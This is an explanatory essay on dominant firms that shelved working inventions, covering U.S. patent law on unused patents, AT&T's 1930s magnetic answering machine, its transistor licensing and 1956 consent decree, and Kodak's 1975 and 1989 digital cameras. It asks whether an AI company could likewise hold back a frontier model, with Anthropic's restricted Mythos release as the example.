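# Dominant firms that shelved inventions, and whether an AI leader could do the same

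## What does it mean to shelve an invention?

A company that has trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model better than any on sale has to decide whether to sell it. Selling brings in revenue and customers, but it also shows rivals what is possible and makes the model available to people who might misuse it. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also wrote that being ahead gives a company more influence over how others behave but speeds up the whole field.

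Firms faced versions of this decision long before AI. The telephone company AT&T stopped work on magnetic recording, Kodak built a digital camera in 1975, and Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built much of the modern personal computer. These situations have little in common, though people often tell them as one story, in which a dominant firm buries an invention that threatens it. A firm is dominant when its market share is so large that its choices largely decide what customers can buy.

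### Four situations that popular accounts merge

Some inventions stay off the market because they do not work well enough to sell. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004), a law-review article on suppressed technology, includes Charles Pogue's carburettor among its examples. Some observers of the motor trade believed in 1936 that it could take a car more than 200 miles on a gallon of petrol. The evidence is a trade-magazine report from that year. Nobody has since shown that the device could do this, and if it could not, there was nothing to suppress.

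Shelving an invention means deciding not to sell, license or further develop it even though it works. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a clear example in the *Paper Bag Patent Case* of 1908. The Eastern Paper Bag Company owned a patent on a bag-making machine by an inventor named Liddell. A test done for the lawsuit showed that the machine worked, but Eastern had never used it in a factory or licensed it to anyone.

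A firm can also under-commercialise an invention, which means selling or licensing it but earning far less from it than others later do. The economist David Teece opens *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, with the example of EMI, a British company whose engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CAT scanner, a machine that produces cross-sectional pictures of the body. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. Within six years it had lost its market lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business to later entrants.

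Restricted release, finally, means giving a model only to selected outside users. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account of how Anthropic did this with a class of models called Mythos. The company had the models in February 2026 but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them. It made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. For those four months, the partners were using the technology, but almost no one could buy it.

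Outsiders often cannot tell which of these situations a firm is in. A company that says it is holding back a dangerous or disruptive product may have a product that fails in testing, and it has an incentive to give the more flattering explanation.

### The narrower meaning of suppression

Writers on patents tend to call shelving an invention "suppression", a word that suggests wrongdoing. Saunders and Levine use the definition from Floyd Vaughan's 1956 book on the American patent system: "the shelving of an invention which others would like to manufacture or use". Vaughan added that the term implies an invention at least as good as anything already in use.

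Later in the article, they narrow the definition of suppression further, to patented technology that an owner or licensee leaves unused and refuses to license in order to stifle competition. A firm that drops an invention because production would cost too much or demand has fallen has also shelved it, but that is an ordinary business judgement, not suppression.

A firm's motive and an invention's merit are both hard to establish. Saunders and Levine say they did not assess whether the technologies in their cases were superior or marketable, or check whether anyone had sold them elsewhere, so some of their examples may fail their own test. The broader term, shelving, is useful because one can apply it without knowing the firm's motive.

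### The legal right to leave a patent unused

In the United States, a patent owner has no duty to use the patented invention. A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited term, which was seventeen years in the first half of the twentieth century. The owner could already use the invention without a patent, so leaving the invention unused does not weaken the right to exclude others.

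The U.S. Supreme Court settled the point in Eastern's suit against a competitor, the Continental Paper Bag Company. Both companies' machines used a plate to fold the bottom of the bag against a rotating cylinder. They kept the plate and cylinder in contact in different ways, but the courts found them similar enough for Continental's to infringe. Continental's machine had been a commercial success for some years. Its lawyers argued that an owner who had unreasonably left an invention unused should not get an injunction, an order to stop, and should have to sue for money instead. They also argued that Eastern had left Liddell's machine unused because, given the cost of building new machines, it could earn more by keeping its old ones.

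The justices were willing to assume all of this, but they doubted that it was unreasonable to avoid the expense of re-equipping a factory, and they noted that the case involved no shortage of bags and no rise in prices. They held that an owner may use property or not, "without question of motive". Congress had limited that freedom for foreign patentees in 1832 by requiring them to bring their inventions into public use in the United States within a year, but it repealed the requirement in 1836. The Court left open whether the public interest might some day justify refusing an injunction. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought it did in this case.

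The best-known attack on the rule came in a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1945 case *Special Equipment Co. v. Coe*. A company with a machine for preparing pears for canning wanted a separate patent on part of the mechanism, so that competitors could not copy that part. The majority found no evidence that the company meant to leave it unused, and ruled in the company's favour. Justice William Douglas, joined by Justices Black and Murphy, dissented and rejected the 1908 decision itself: "I think it is time to be rid of that rule."

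Douglas argued that the Constitution lets Congress grant inventors exclusive rights only as a means "to promote the progress of science and useful arts", and that an owner who blocks a technology works against that end. He asked whether a patentee could withhold the cure for a dread disease for seventeen years, and saw no difference in principle between that and suppressing any other patent for private advantage. He would refuse a patent if the applicant clearly meant to suppress the invention. If the patent already existed, he would let anyone use the invention if they paid a reasonable royalty. This is a form of compulsory licensing, a legal order that makes a firm let others use its patents. Douglas exempted inventors who intended to go into production but had not yet found the money.

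The majority had two answers. First, reformers had often asked Congress for compulsory licensing or forfeiture of unused patents, and Congress had not acted. Second, a patent owner has to publish a full description of the invention, and everyone may use it when the term ends, whereas an inventor without a patent can keep it secret. The second answer is stronger, because penalising non-use would make secrecy more attractive.

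Douglas's view has not prevailed. Saunders and Levine point out that the Patent Act now provides that refusing to license a patent is not misuse of it. But the remedies have become less certain. In *eBay Inc. v. Mercexchange, L.L.C* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both a general rule against injunctions for owners who do not use their patents and the lower court's practice of granting injunctions almost automatically. The owner must show an irreparable injury that money cannot adequately compensate, and the judge must also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. A firm may still leave its patent unused, but it may sometimes have to accept payment from an infringer it would rather have stopped.

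An AI company that keeps a model to itself hardly needs this law. The model is a file on the company's own computers, so the company can keep outsiders away from it without a patent, and it publishes no description that others could use later. The model is closer to the secret, unpatented invention that the majority had in mind in 1945.

### Why a firm may hold back something that works

The most familiar reason for shelving an invention is cannibalisation, in which a firm's new product takes sales from its existing one. A firm that already profits well from the old product gains only the difference in profit when it releases the new one. Romanoff, a caviar company, developed a synthetic caviar that would have sold for a quarter of the price of the best real caviar, but apparently never marketed it because it did not want to compete with itself.

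Suppose an established firm's old product earns $60 million a year, and a new one would earn $100 million but wipe out the old one's earnings. The firm would gain only $40 million a year by launching it, while a newcomer would gain the full $100 million. The firm therefore has less incentive to launch, but this assumes that no newcomer can. Once a rival can launch the new product, the $60 million is at risk whatever the firm does, so holding back protects very little.

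Even a secure monopolist may want to go ahead with a new product. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a theoretical paper, models a new product that is a partial substitute for an old one. A monopolist selling both has a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer competing with the seller of the old product, if and only if the new product has higher quality. This is plausibly because the monopolist can set both prices together, whereas the newcomer has to compete with the old product for customers. An AI company whose new model is plainly better than its old one may therefore have less to fear from cannibalisation than the caviar story suggests.

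A firm may also lack complementary assets, meaning the factories, sales force, network or brand needed to make money from an invention. Teece argues that technical know-how almost always needs such assets to earn a profit, and that their owner can end up with much of the gain. A firm that foresees this may decide not to develop the invention. Drug companies turned down a protein from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that promised to make the anaemia drug EPO work at lower doses. The laboratory's licensing officer, writing unofficially, said they did so because another firm, Amgen, held the rights to EPO, and that Amgen declined because patients would then need less of its drug.

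A firm may fear lawsuits as well as lost sales, because a new product can imply something damaging about the ones it already sells. In the 1960s and 1970s, the tobacco company Liggett & Myers developed a cigarette called XA that it believed was less carcinogenic. It never sold XA, partly because a safer cigarette would have implied that its other cigarettes were unsafe. This account comes largely from James Mold, a Liggett research director, as quoted in a lawsuit against the industry. Mold also reported a threat of reprisal from Philip Morris, which may have been another reason.

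Regulation can keep a working invention off the market, or make selling it so slow and expensive to arrange that a firm gives up. A drug maker, for instance, cannot sell a new medicine without official approval. Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory tests of AI for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

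The last reason is that a firm judges that a product could seriously harm the public in the wrong hands. Anthropic's four-month restriction of Mythos is the obvious example. In an essay of June 2026, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an early version, had revealed risks to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. A company's own account of its motives deserves some caution, particularly when it makes the company look responsible. Still, the decision also hurt Anthropic, at least by Amodei's account. Constantin quotes him as saying that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

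### AI models and how customers reach them

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A long and expensive training process sets their values. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

Most customers never receive the file. They type questions into an app or website, or connect their own software to the model over the internet, and computers that the developer owns or rents send back the answers. Teece observes that a firm can rely on trade secrecy to protect against copying only if it can offer a product to the public while hiding the underlying technology. In his time, this usually meant chemical formulas and industrial processes. An AI model kept on those computers also meets this condition, because customers see the answers but not the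 weights.

The protection is incomplete because a rival can capture some of a model's ability without seeing its weights, by training a weaker model on its outputs. This is called distillation. It requires access to those outputs, which gives a leading company another reason to limit access. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall copies already in circulation.

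Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it. Staff can have an unreleased model write software or help with research, so it need not sit unused as Liddell's machine did. A company's lead is the time a rival needs to match what the company already has. Rivals can close the gap by copying or by independent invention, which means reaching the same result without copying.

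### What a historical case can show about AI

Good records can show that a firm shelved a working invention and how the technology reached the public anyway. They can also disprove a popular story by showing that the invention did not work or that the firm did sell it. Motive is harder to establish, even with a full court record. In the paper-bag litigation, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the trial court had concluded Eastern collected patents to shut out competitors, while the appeals court could find no reason in the evidence for Eastern's failure to use the patent at issue.

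A handful of cases is weak evidence of how often firms shelve inventions. People remember a shelved invention mainly when somebody else later made a fortune from it. Inventions that a firm dropped and nobody revived leave few traces, whether or not they were worth developing. Saunders and Levine, who collected cases of suppression, tried to build a model to predict it but gave up because so much depended on the circumstances.

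These lessons are also hard to apply to AI. Justice Anthony Kennedy observed in a separate opinion in the eBay case that past practice is most instructive when the new circumstances closely resemble the old, and the same holds for business history. Fear of cannibalisation or lawsuits could plausibly influence managers at an AI company much as it did at Romanoff or Liggett. The pace of competition may be less comparable. Eastern's patent let it lawfully keep competitors from using Liddell's invention for seventeen years, whereas Amodei put Anthropic's lead at several months and thought a four-month delay had used up a good part of it.

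## Why did AT&T stop its own work on magnetic recording?

AT&T ran most of the American telephone network, which gave it a stronger way to keep a device off the market than Eastern had with its patent on a bag-making machine. An answering machine is useless to someone who isn't allowed to connect it to a telephone line. In the early 1930s, one of AT&T's engineers built an answering machine that recorded messages on magnetic tape. Managers chose not to sell it, and Americans could not buy a magnetic answering machine until the early 1950s.

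American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) was the parent of a group of companies called the Bell System. Its operating companies ran the telephone lines, Western Electric made their equipment, and Bell Labs, founded in 1925, did the research. By 1956, the group owned or controlled 98% of the country's facilities for long-distance calls and 85% of those for short-distance calls, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). The operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which gave it more than 90% of the market and left an outside inventor with a better telephone almost no one to sell it to.

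Bell Labs did much basic science because nobody knew which branch would help telephony. One result was a large stock of idle patents. According to Watzinger and colleagues, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telephone regulator, counted 9,255 patents that Bell owned or controlled in 1934, of which the company was using only 4,225. AT&T had no legal duty to use the rest, and the count does not show how many of them worked or why the company did not use them. Some patents were probably worth more for use against competitors than for making products. Saunders and Levine quote a patent attorney for American Bell, an earlier Bell company, who wrote in 1892 that lawsuits kept competitors "in a nervous and excited condition".

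### How Hickman's recorder worked

Magnetic recording began outside AT&T. Valdemar Poulsen, an assistant at the Copenhagen telephone company, invented a recorder called the telegraphone in 1898 and showed it in Paris in 1900. In such a machine, an electromagnet turns the electrical signal from a microphone or telephone line into a changing magnetic field. A steel wire moving past the magnet keeps a magnetic trace of the sound. When the wire runs past again, the trace produces an electrical signal, which an earpiece turns back into sound.

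Poulsen's telegraphone went on sale in the United States in 1903 for dictation and recording telephone messages, according to Invention & Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000). It sold badly. *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995), a history of the telegraphone, estimates that its American manufacturer sold no more than 170 of its wire machines, including sales after its 1920 bankruptcy.

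Bell Labs began working on magnetic recording in 1930 and assigned the work to an engineer, Clarence Hickman. He described it in a 1978 letter to his great-niece, which appears in *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady, 1999). Bell Labs gave him a telegraphone, which used piano wire and had to run at about six feet per second to give much of a result. Hickman replaced the wire with steel tape an eighth of an inch wide and a thousandth of an inch thick, and placed the magnet's poles opposite each other. These changes gave much better recordings at only about nine inches per second.

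The slower speed made an answering machine far more practical. A one-minute message had needed 360 feet of wire, but now it needed only 45 feet of tape. A machine could also erase a message from magnetic tape and record another in its place, which it could not do with a phonograph disc.

By 1934, Hickman had an answering machine about six feet tall in his office. If nobody picked up, it beeped and recorded the caller's message. Callers to Bell Labs left messages on such a machine for six months that year, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. Saunders and Levine report successful tests inside the company and limited trials outside it. Bell's engineers eventually built a fairly small, self-contained version too. The invention worked, but a trial at an engineering laboratory doesn't show much about what an ordinary customer would have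 paid for it or how often it would have broken down.

### Why managers feared recorded calls

Most of what historians know about the decision comes from Mark Clark, a historian of technology who found Hickman's laboratory notebook and company memoranda about the recorder in the Bell archives. Saunders and Levine summarise his 1993 research. Outside firms, including the Dictaphone Corporation, were pressing Bell to make magnetic recorders, but AT&T's managers worried about what would happen to ordinary telephone calls if people knew that the other party might be recording.

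An AT&T executive wrote in 1930, four years before Hickman's prototype, that if callers thought it reasonably likely that a recorder was on the line, "it would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". According to the memoranda, businesspeople might stop negotiating by telephone if a recording could later be used to challenge a written contract, and people with something illegal or immoral to discuss would stop calling altogether. Wiretapping was legal at the time, so customers were already uneasy about privacy. Managers thought recording threatened universal service, the company's aim of connecting everyone to one telephone system.

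The American Telegraphone Company, which sold Poulsen's machine, had made a similar argument, claiming that AT&T feared losing the calls people made for "corrupt business schemes" and "social duplicity". It said these calls made up as much as a third of AT&T's business, but the figure is unreliable because the company was trying to sell recorders and had reason to exaggerate.

Answering machines could have made telephone calls less attractive, much as Liggett's safer cigarette could have made its existing cigarettes less attractive. This was not cannibalisation in the usual sense, because nobody would buy an answering machine instead of making calls. But AT&T earned its money from calls, so even a small drop in calling could have cost it more than it would have earned from selling recorders.

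The fear proved wrong. Recorders became common and people kept using telephones, as the law professor Tim Wu points out in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, an excerpt from his 2010 book. Wu calls the managers delusional, which seems too harsh given what they knew in 1934. But a company with competitors would have had to weigh the fear against the risk that a rival would sell the machine first. Without that risk, AT&T could act on a guess about its customers and never find out whether it was right.

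Clark's research also points to motives that had little to do with privacy. AT&T wanted to control the telephone system and keep devices it did not own off its circuits. It may have been interested in expanding into radio, film and television, but it knew that entering new markets would attract antitrust attention. In 1926, it agreed with a group of radio companies to withdraw from broadcasting, phonographs and motion pictures, so a general-purpose sound recorder might also have caused trouble under that agreement. The memoranda are good evidence that managers worried about recorded calls, but not of how much that worry mattered compared with the other motives.

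AT&T did offer another way to handle missed calls. From 1936, a small business could have its calls forwarded to a distant switchboard, where an operator at a private answering service wrote down the messages. AT&T leased the switchboards to these services, according to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*. The answering services were expensive but reliable, and they did not record anyone's voice.

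### Why the decision held

Some other companies made answering machines. Machines based on the phonograph were available in the United States from the early 1920s, but AT&T's opposition confined them to large firms' private telephone systems. AT&T did not allow customers to attach other companies' equipment to its network, and for some years the FCC also prohibited other companies' answering machines.

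AT&T's rule on attachments gave it much stronger protection than a patent would have, because a rival can wait for a patent to expire or design around it. The rule applied to every answering machine, whatever was inside it, and had no expiry date. In Teece's terms, the network was a complementary asset that every maker of answering machines needed, and AT&T owned most of it. An engineer who independently invented a better machine than Hickman's would still have needed AT&T's permission to connect it to the network.

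The rule did not apply to recorders that worked without a telephone line, and AT&T's decision mattered much less for those. In 1927, the German chemist Fritz Pfleumer coated paper tape with powdered steel. Plastic tape coated with iron oxide soon followed, and the German company AEG used it in a recorder called the Magnetophon. Steel has poor magnetic properties, so coated tape suited the technology better than Hickman's solid steel. American soldiers brought Magnetophons home after the Second World War, according to MIT Technology Review's *Making Steel Speak*, and by 1947 Bing Crosby's radio show was using a captured one.

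American firms also entered the field during the war, when the government paid the Armour Research Foundation and the Brush Development Company to develop and supply magnetic recorders for the armed forces. Saunders and Levine say this work later stimulated consumer demand and created markets for AT&T's competitors.

AT&T therefore delayed one use of magnetic recording in one country. The ban may also have been less complete inside AT&T than Wu suggests. Wu writes that AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop all research into magnetic storage, but also quotes Clark's narrower statement that AT&T "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use". Recording History adds that Bell Labs eventually found a small market for its tape recorders, although it neglected the steel-tape technology.

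### The "sixty years" story

According to Wu's excerpt, Hickman's research remained unknown for more than sixty years, until Clark found the notebook in the 1990s. The public had magnetic answering machines long before then, although the excerpt's title suggests that the world waited sixty years for them. *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections*, citing Clark, dates the first ones on the American market to 1953. Smithsonian magazine says AT&T offered the technology to its customers seventeen years after the 1934 trial, which would be 1951. By either date, the delay after Hickman's prototype was less than twenty years, several of which were war years.

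AT&T's opposition was one of several obstacles to magnetic recording. *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* attributes the telegraphone's failure mainly to Denmark's position on the edge of the technological world, the inventors' tendency to think too much in terms of telephones, and bad management at the American telegraphone company. Clark (1993), in a paper for audio engineers, also refers to social and economic factors that slowed magnetic recording in the United States. Smithsonian magazine says that AT&T suppressed the innovation for more than half a century, but that figure is possible only if the count starts with Poulsen's demonstration in 1900.

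Wu also describes Hickman's machine as decades ahead of its time and without equal in the world. It may have had no equal as a working answering machine for a public telephone network, but a German company had marketed a wire recorder for telephone messages and dictation in 1925, and Pfleumer had already made coated tape. If AT&T had gone ahead, Americans would probably have had answering machines sooner. It is much less clear that cassettes or computer storage would have come sooner, since those depended on coated materials that Hickman was not using.

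### Was mobile telephony another case?

Saunders and Levine also accuse AT&T of suppressing wireless telephony for more than four decades, but the evidence is weaker. In 1909, the AT&T engineer John Carty urged the company to research wireless as a defence against radio. Under the 1926 agreement, AT&T obtained exclusive licences to the two-way wireless telephone patents of General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which left it with little competition and little reason to hurry. Saunders and Levine say only that they "suspect" it held back to protect its existing network and keep out new entrants. They do not discuss the role of the regulator, the FCC. Bell Labs developed cellular telephone technology in 1947, but AT&T needed the FCC's permission to use the radio frequencies for a mobile network, and the FCC did not authorise commercial cellular service until the early 1980s. AT&T's hold on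 the patents may help explain slow progress before the war, but much of the later delay was outside its control. In the case of the answering machine, AT&T had a working device and itself decided not to offer it.

### Why AT&T licensed the transistor

Although AT&T stopped its own work on magnetic recording, it shared its most important invention, the transistor, with other companies. Transistors switch and amplify electric current, as vacuum tubes did, but are smaller, more reliable and more efficient. Bell Labs physicists invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T announced it in 1948 and began licensing the patents on standard terms in 1952. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes AT&T's efforts to spread the technology. Licensees paid $25,000 in advance, which counted towards later royalties. In April 1952, Bell Labs held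 a nine-day course for more than 100 people from almost 40 companies, covering manufacturing methods that the patents did not fully explain. More than 30 companies then took licences. AT&T waived royalties on transistor hearing aids in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on hearing devices.

The main difference was an antitrust suit. In January 1949, the U.S. government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power by charging high prices for the transistor, and commentators at the time saw the generous terms as a political move. Some Bell engineers also had a technical reason. Jack Morton, for example, argued that AT&T could learn from what other companies did with the device.

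The transistor was also much easier for AT&T to share. AT&T could use better and cheaper transistors in its own equipment no matter who improved them, and companies that put them in pocket radios took no telephone calls away from it. But AT&T's managers thought a recorder on the telephone line might damage their main business. So the comparison does not show that the antitrust suit alone changed AT&T's behaviour.

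Other companies made good use of the licences. Sony, then a young firm struggling to stay in business, took one in 1953 and by 1957 had released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors on Bell's course.

Nagler and colleagues measured the wider effect by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's transistor patents. They compared 72 transistor patents with non-Bell patents from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations before 1952. After the licensing began, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group. They rose no further when AT&T had to drop its royalties to zero in 1956, which suggests that access and instruction mattered more than price. The published version, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger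 (2022), concludes that both the courses and the licences were important.

No other patent matches the transistor very well, and some of the inventions that followed might have appeared anyway, only later. To address the poor match, Nagler and colleagues also compared citations to the same patents from different fields. They found an increase outside telecommunications but not inside it.

### What happened when AT&T had to share its patents

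The government's suit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, largely because the Department of Defense lobbied for it, arguing that the Bell System was vital to national security. In return, AT&T agreed to stay out of every business except telecommunications and to license all its existing patents free of charge. This compulsory licensing covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Before the decree, AT&T had typically charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the net sales price.

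Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether the patents had been holding other inventors back. They could not observe what would have happened without it, so they looked for patents that should have followed the same course. They matched each Bell patent with non-Bell patents published in the same year, in the same technology class and with the same number of citations in the five years before 1949, when the suit began. This produced a sample of 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 comparison patents. They then estimated the equation:

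*citations = a + b₁ × Bell + b₂ × After + b₃ × (Bell × After) + error*

"Citations" means the number a patent received from other companies in a given year. "Bell" is 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for any other, while "After" is 1 for the years 1955 to 1960 and 0 for 1949 to 1954. The second term accounts for lasting differences between Bell patents and the rest, and the third for changes that affected all patents, such as the fall in citations as patents age. The coefficient b₃ measures the extra change in citations to Bell patents once companies could expect free licences. The treatment period begins in 1955 because AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954, and other companies could anticipate the settlement.

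Without the decree, the average Bell patent in the sample would have received an estimated 0.115 citations a year from other companies. The decree added 0.020, an increase of about 17%. In absolute terms this is small, roughly one extra citation a year for every fifty patents, or about 940 across all 7,820 patents over the period. Watzinger and colleagues put the value of the resulting patents at up to $5.7 billion, an upper bound that assumes none of those inventions would have existed without the decree.

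The result depends on the assumption that, without the decree, citations to Bell and non-Bell patents would have followed the same trend, as they did from 1949 to 1954. Watzinger and colleagues also looked at four large companies that already had patent-sharing agreements with Bell and so gained nothing from the decree. Those companies did not start citing Bell patents more, so it is unlikely that citations rose because Bell's technologies had become fashionable. Bell cited its own patents slightly less after the decree, but not by enough to offset the increase in citations from other companies.

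The abstract of the later published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also reports a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications, but gives no percentage. *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, gives a maximum value of $5.8 billion and dates the rise in citations to 1956. When Nagler and colleagues repeated the 2020 analysis without the transistor patents, the increase was still about 17% of the comparison group's average, so the transistor alone does not explain the result.

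Young and small firms and individual inventors gained the most from the decree. They increased their citations of Bell patents by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else, and accounted for around 70% of the total increase. Before the decree, AT&T had often preferred to license its patents in exchange for access to other companies' patents, and new firms had few to offer. The industries that gained included audio and video equipment, measuring instruments and motor vehicles.

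In telecommunications, the decree produced no measurable increase in citations. Bell kept patenting new telecommunications technology at a healthy rate, which is evidence against one explanation Watzinger and colleagues considered, that the field had run out of ideas. A broader count of all new patents in the affected fields shows some increase in telecommunications, but less than elsewhere.

The more likely explanation is that free patents did not give anyone access to AT&T's customers. A witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was rather useless "if there is no market in which you can sell the product". The operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A second antitrust suit, filed in 1974, finally broke up the Bell System in the early 1980s and opened the market for telephone equipment to competition.

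## Did Kodak bury the digital camera?

AT&T could keep answering machines off the market because they were useless without its telephone lines. Kodak sold most of America's film, but it had no similar way to stop an electronics company from selling a camera that didn't need film.

Kodak made more of its money from film than from cameras. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) traces this approach to the founder, George Eastman, who sold cameras cheaply and expected each one to use at least twenty rolls of film. When a Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, the company had 90% of American film sales and 85% of camera sales, according to a Harvard case study cited by the website Nearby Café. IPWatchdog's *The Rise and Fall of the Company that Invented Digital Cameras* gives a lower peak share of the film market, about 70%, and a gross margin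 on film (the share of revenue left after production costs) of nearly 70%.

Kodak could not have sold its 1975 digital camera to anyone, though the popular story is that it hid the camera to protect these profits. The headline of Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975* includes the claim that the inventor's bosses "never let it see the light of day". There is a better case that Kodak shelved a camera that two of its engineers built in 1989.

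### The 1975 prototype

In late 1974, Steve Sasson, a young electrical engineer in one of Kodak's research laboratories, was asked by his supervisor, Gareth Lloyd, to find a use for a light-sensitive chip called a charge-coupled device (CCD). Researchers at Bell Labs had conceived the CCD in 1969, and the first ones suitable for taking pictures had just gone on sale. Sasson described the project in a lecture transcribed by the UVA School of Medicine (2019). He had part-time help from two technicians and almost no money, so he took the lens from a movie camera. The finished camera was the size of a toaster and weighed about eight and a half pounds.

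The CCD had 100 rows of 100 pixels, and each exposure lasted a twentieth of a second. The camera turned the charge on each pixel into a four-bit number, which allowed sixteen shades from black to white. A picture took up 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 bits, or 5,000 bytes. The camera held these in memory while it copied them to a cassette tape, which took 23 seconds. To see the picture, Sasson moved the tape to a separate playback unit, which filled in extra lines and sent the image to a television. In an interview for MegaPixel's *Steven Sasson*, he said he had allowed 30 pictures per tape so that it would resemble a roll of film.

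In December 1975, Steve Sasson photographed Joy Marshall, a technician who worked down the hall. Her dark hair and the pale background came out, but her face was static. Sasson had reversed the order of the four bits in each pixel's brightness value. This left pure black (0000) and pure white (1111) unchanged but scrambled most of the greys in between. He fixed it by swapping some wires, according to PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*.

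The prototype proved that filmless photography was possible, but it was far from a sellable product. The CCD needed twelve separate voltages, and a small error in one could leave it with no output. Sasson built only one camera, with temporary wiring, and it broke down often. The playback unit relied on a computer system that cost several thousand dollars, when almost nobody had a computer at home.

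The pictures were also far too coarse. Sasson asked Kodak's research laboratories how many pixels he would need to match 110 film, the worst consumer format he could think of. They told him one million, or two million for colour, which was 200 times what he had. He then applied Moore's law, which says that the number of components on a chip doubles roughly every two years. A 200-fold increase takes a little under eight doublings, or about fifteen years, and Sasson told managers to expect a wait of fifteen to twenty. Kodak's first two-megapixel consumer camera came out around 1999, later than he had predicted.

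Sony's experience suggests that Kodak's film business was not the main obstacle. Sony had no film sales to protect, but low image quality, high cost and work on a common disk format held up its electronic still camera, the Mavica, for six years. When Sony demonstrated the Mavica in August 1981, it had 279,300 pixels, nearly 28 times as many as Sasson's camera, and Sony expected to charge about $660. By the time it reached the United States in 1987, it cost $4,000. Canon had begun selling an electronic camera the year before for $2,595, plus $2,695 for a device to view the pictures.

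### What Kodak's managers said

Sasson showed his camera to groups of Kodak managers throughout 1976. He photographed the people in the room and displayed the pictures on the television. In a 2005 story in The Spokesman-Review, he said the demonstrations "met with a lot of curiosity, some annoyance", and that some people quietly thought the technology would arrive one day. He told MegaPixel that he "was largely supported by my management". He also remembered a research manager who passed him on the way to a demonstration and said, "I'm glad I'm not you".

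Most of the objections Sasson reports were about customers. In a New York Times interview quoted by PetaPixel's *What Kodak Said About Digital Photography in 1975* (2017), he recalled that managers were sure customers would never choose to view their photographs on a television, since prints were cheap and nobody was complaining about them. He found this odd because people happily watched slides on a wall, but he accepted that a television picture was much worse than a print.

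The best-known quotation comes from a 2008 New York Times story, reprinted as The Bulletin's *At Kodak, some old things are new again* (2008), in which Sasson summed up management's reaction as "that's cute — but don't tell anyone about it". He may have been paraphrasing, because he was speaking more than thirty years later and attributed the words to management in general. Other writers have made the story more dramatic. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lowballing of Kodak's Patent Portfolio* describes "nervous executives" ordering him to take his box away, and V&A's *5 fun facts about digital cameras*, from the London museum, says he was under "strict orders" to keep the technology secret.

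Kodak did not advertise the camera. Sasson said in his lecture that the work was "completely buried", and he told MegaPixel that no public description appeared until a local newspaper article in October 2001. But he and Lloyd applied for a patent in May 1977 and received it in December 1978, so anyone who looked up the patent could have read how the camera worked.

Some managers did worry about film. When Douglass Harvey, who ran Sasson's division, was asked in the late 1970s whether the work should continue, he replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail" (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022, *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, a working paper based on company archives and interviews with 23 former Kodak employees). His answer shows that he feared the technology, but he let the work continue. Kodak had also assigned 22 researchers to electronic image sensors in 1972, and they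 had a working one by 1979. The fact-checking site Snopes rates the claim that Kodak hid the camera a "Mixture", mainly because the device was not ready and Kodak kept developing the technology.

### The camera Kodak could have sold in 1989

By the late 1980s, digital photography was much closer to being useful. In 1986 Kodak built the first CCD image sensor with more than a million pixels. Sasson was working on a machine to send still pictures over telephone lines, and it had to shrink each image file without visibly damaging the picture. His team used the discrete cosine transform, a method that describes an image as a sum of simple patterns and discards detail the eye barely notices. JPEG, now a standard format for photographs, uses the same method.

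CBS News bought one of these machines and used it in 1989 to send pictures out of Beijing during the Tiananmen Square protests, after the Chinese government cut off the network's satellite link. CBS wanted to run a story about the machine. Sasson says Kodak's managers first refused, then agreed on condition that nobody mentioned Kodak, because they were afraid of annoying photographers who used film. This is better evidence of secrecy than anything from 1976, but the machine was already on sale.

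In the same year, Sasson and a colleague, Robert Hills, built a digital single-lens reflex camera, in which the photographer looks through the lens that takes the picture. It had 1.2 megapixels, compressed its images and stored them on memory cards. According to BGR's *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak*, it was good enough to sell, but Kodak decided not to make it. Sasson was told that Kodak could sell the camera but wouldn't, because it would reduce film sales, according to a 2015 New York Times report quoted by Snopes.

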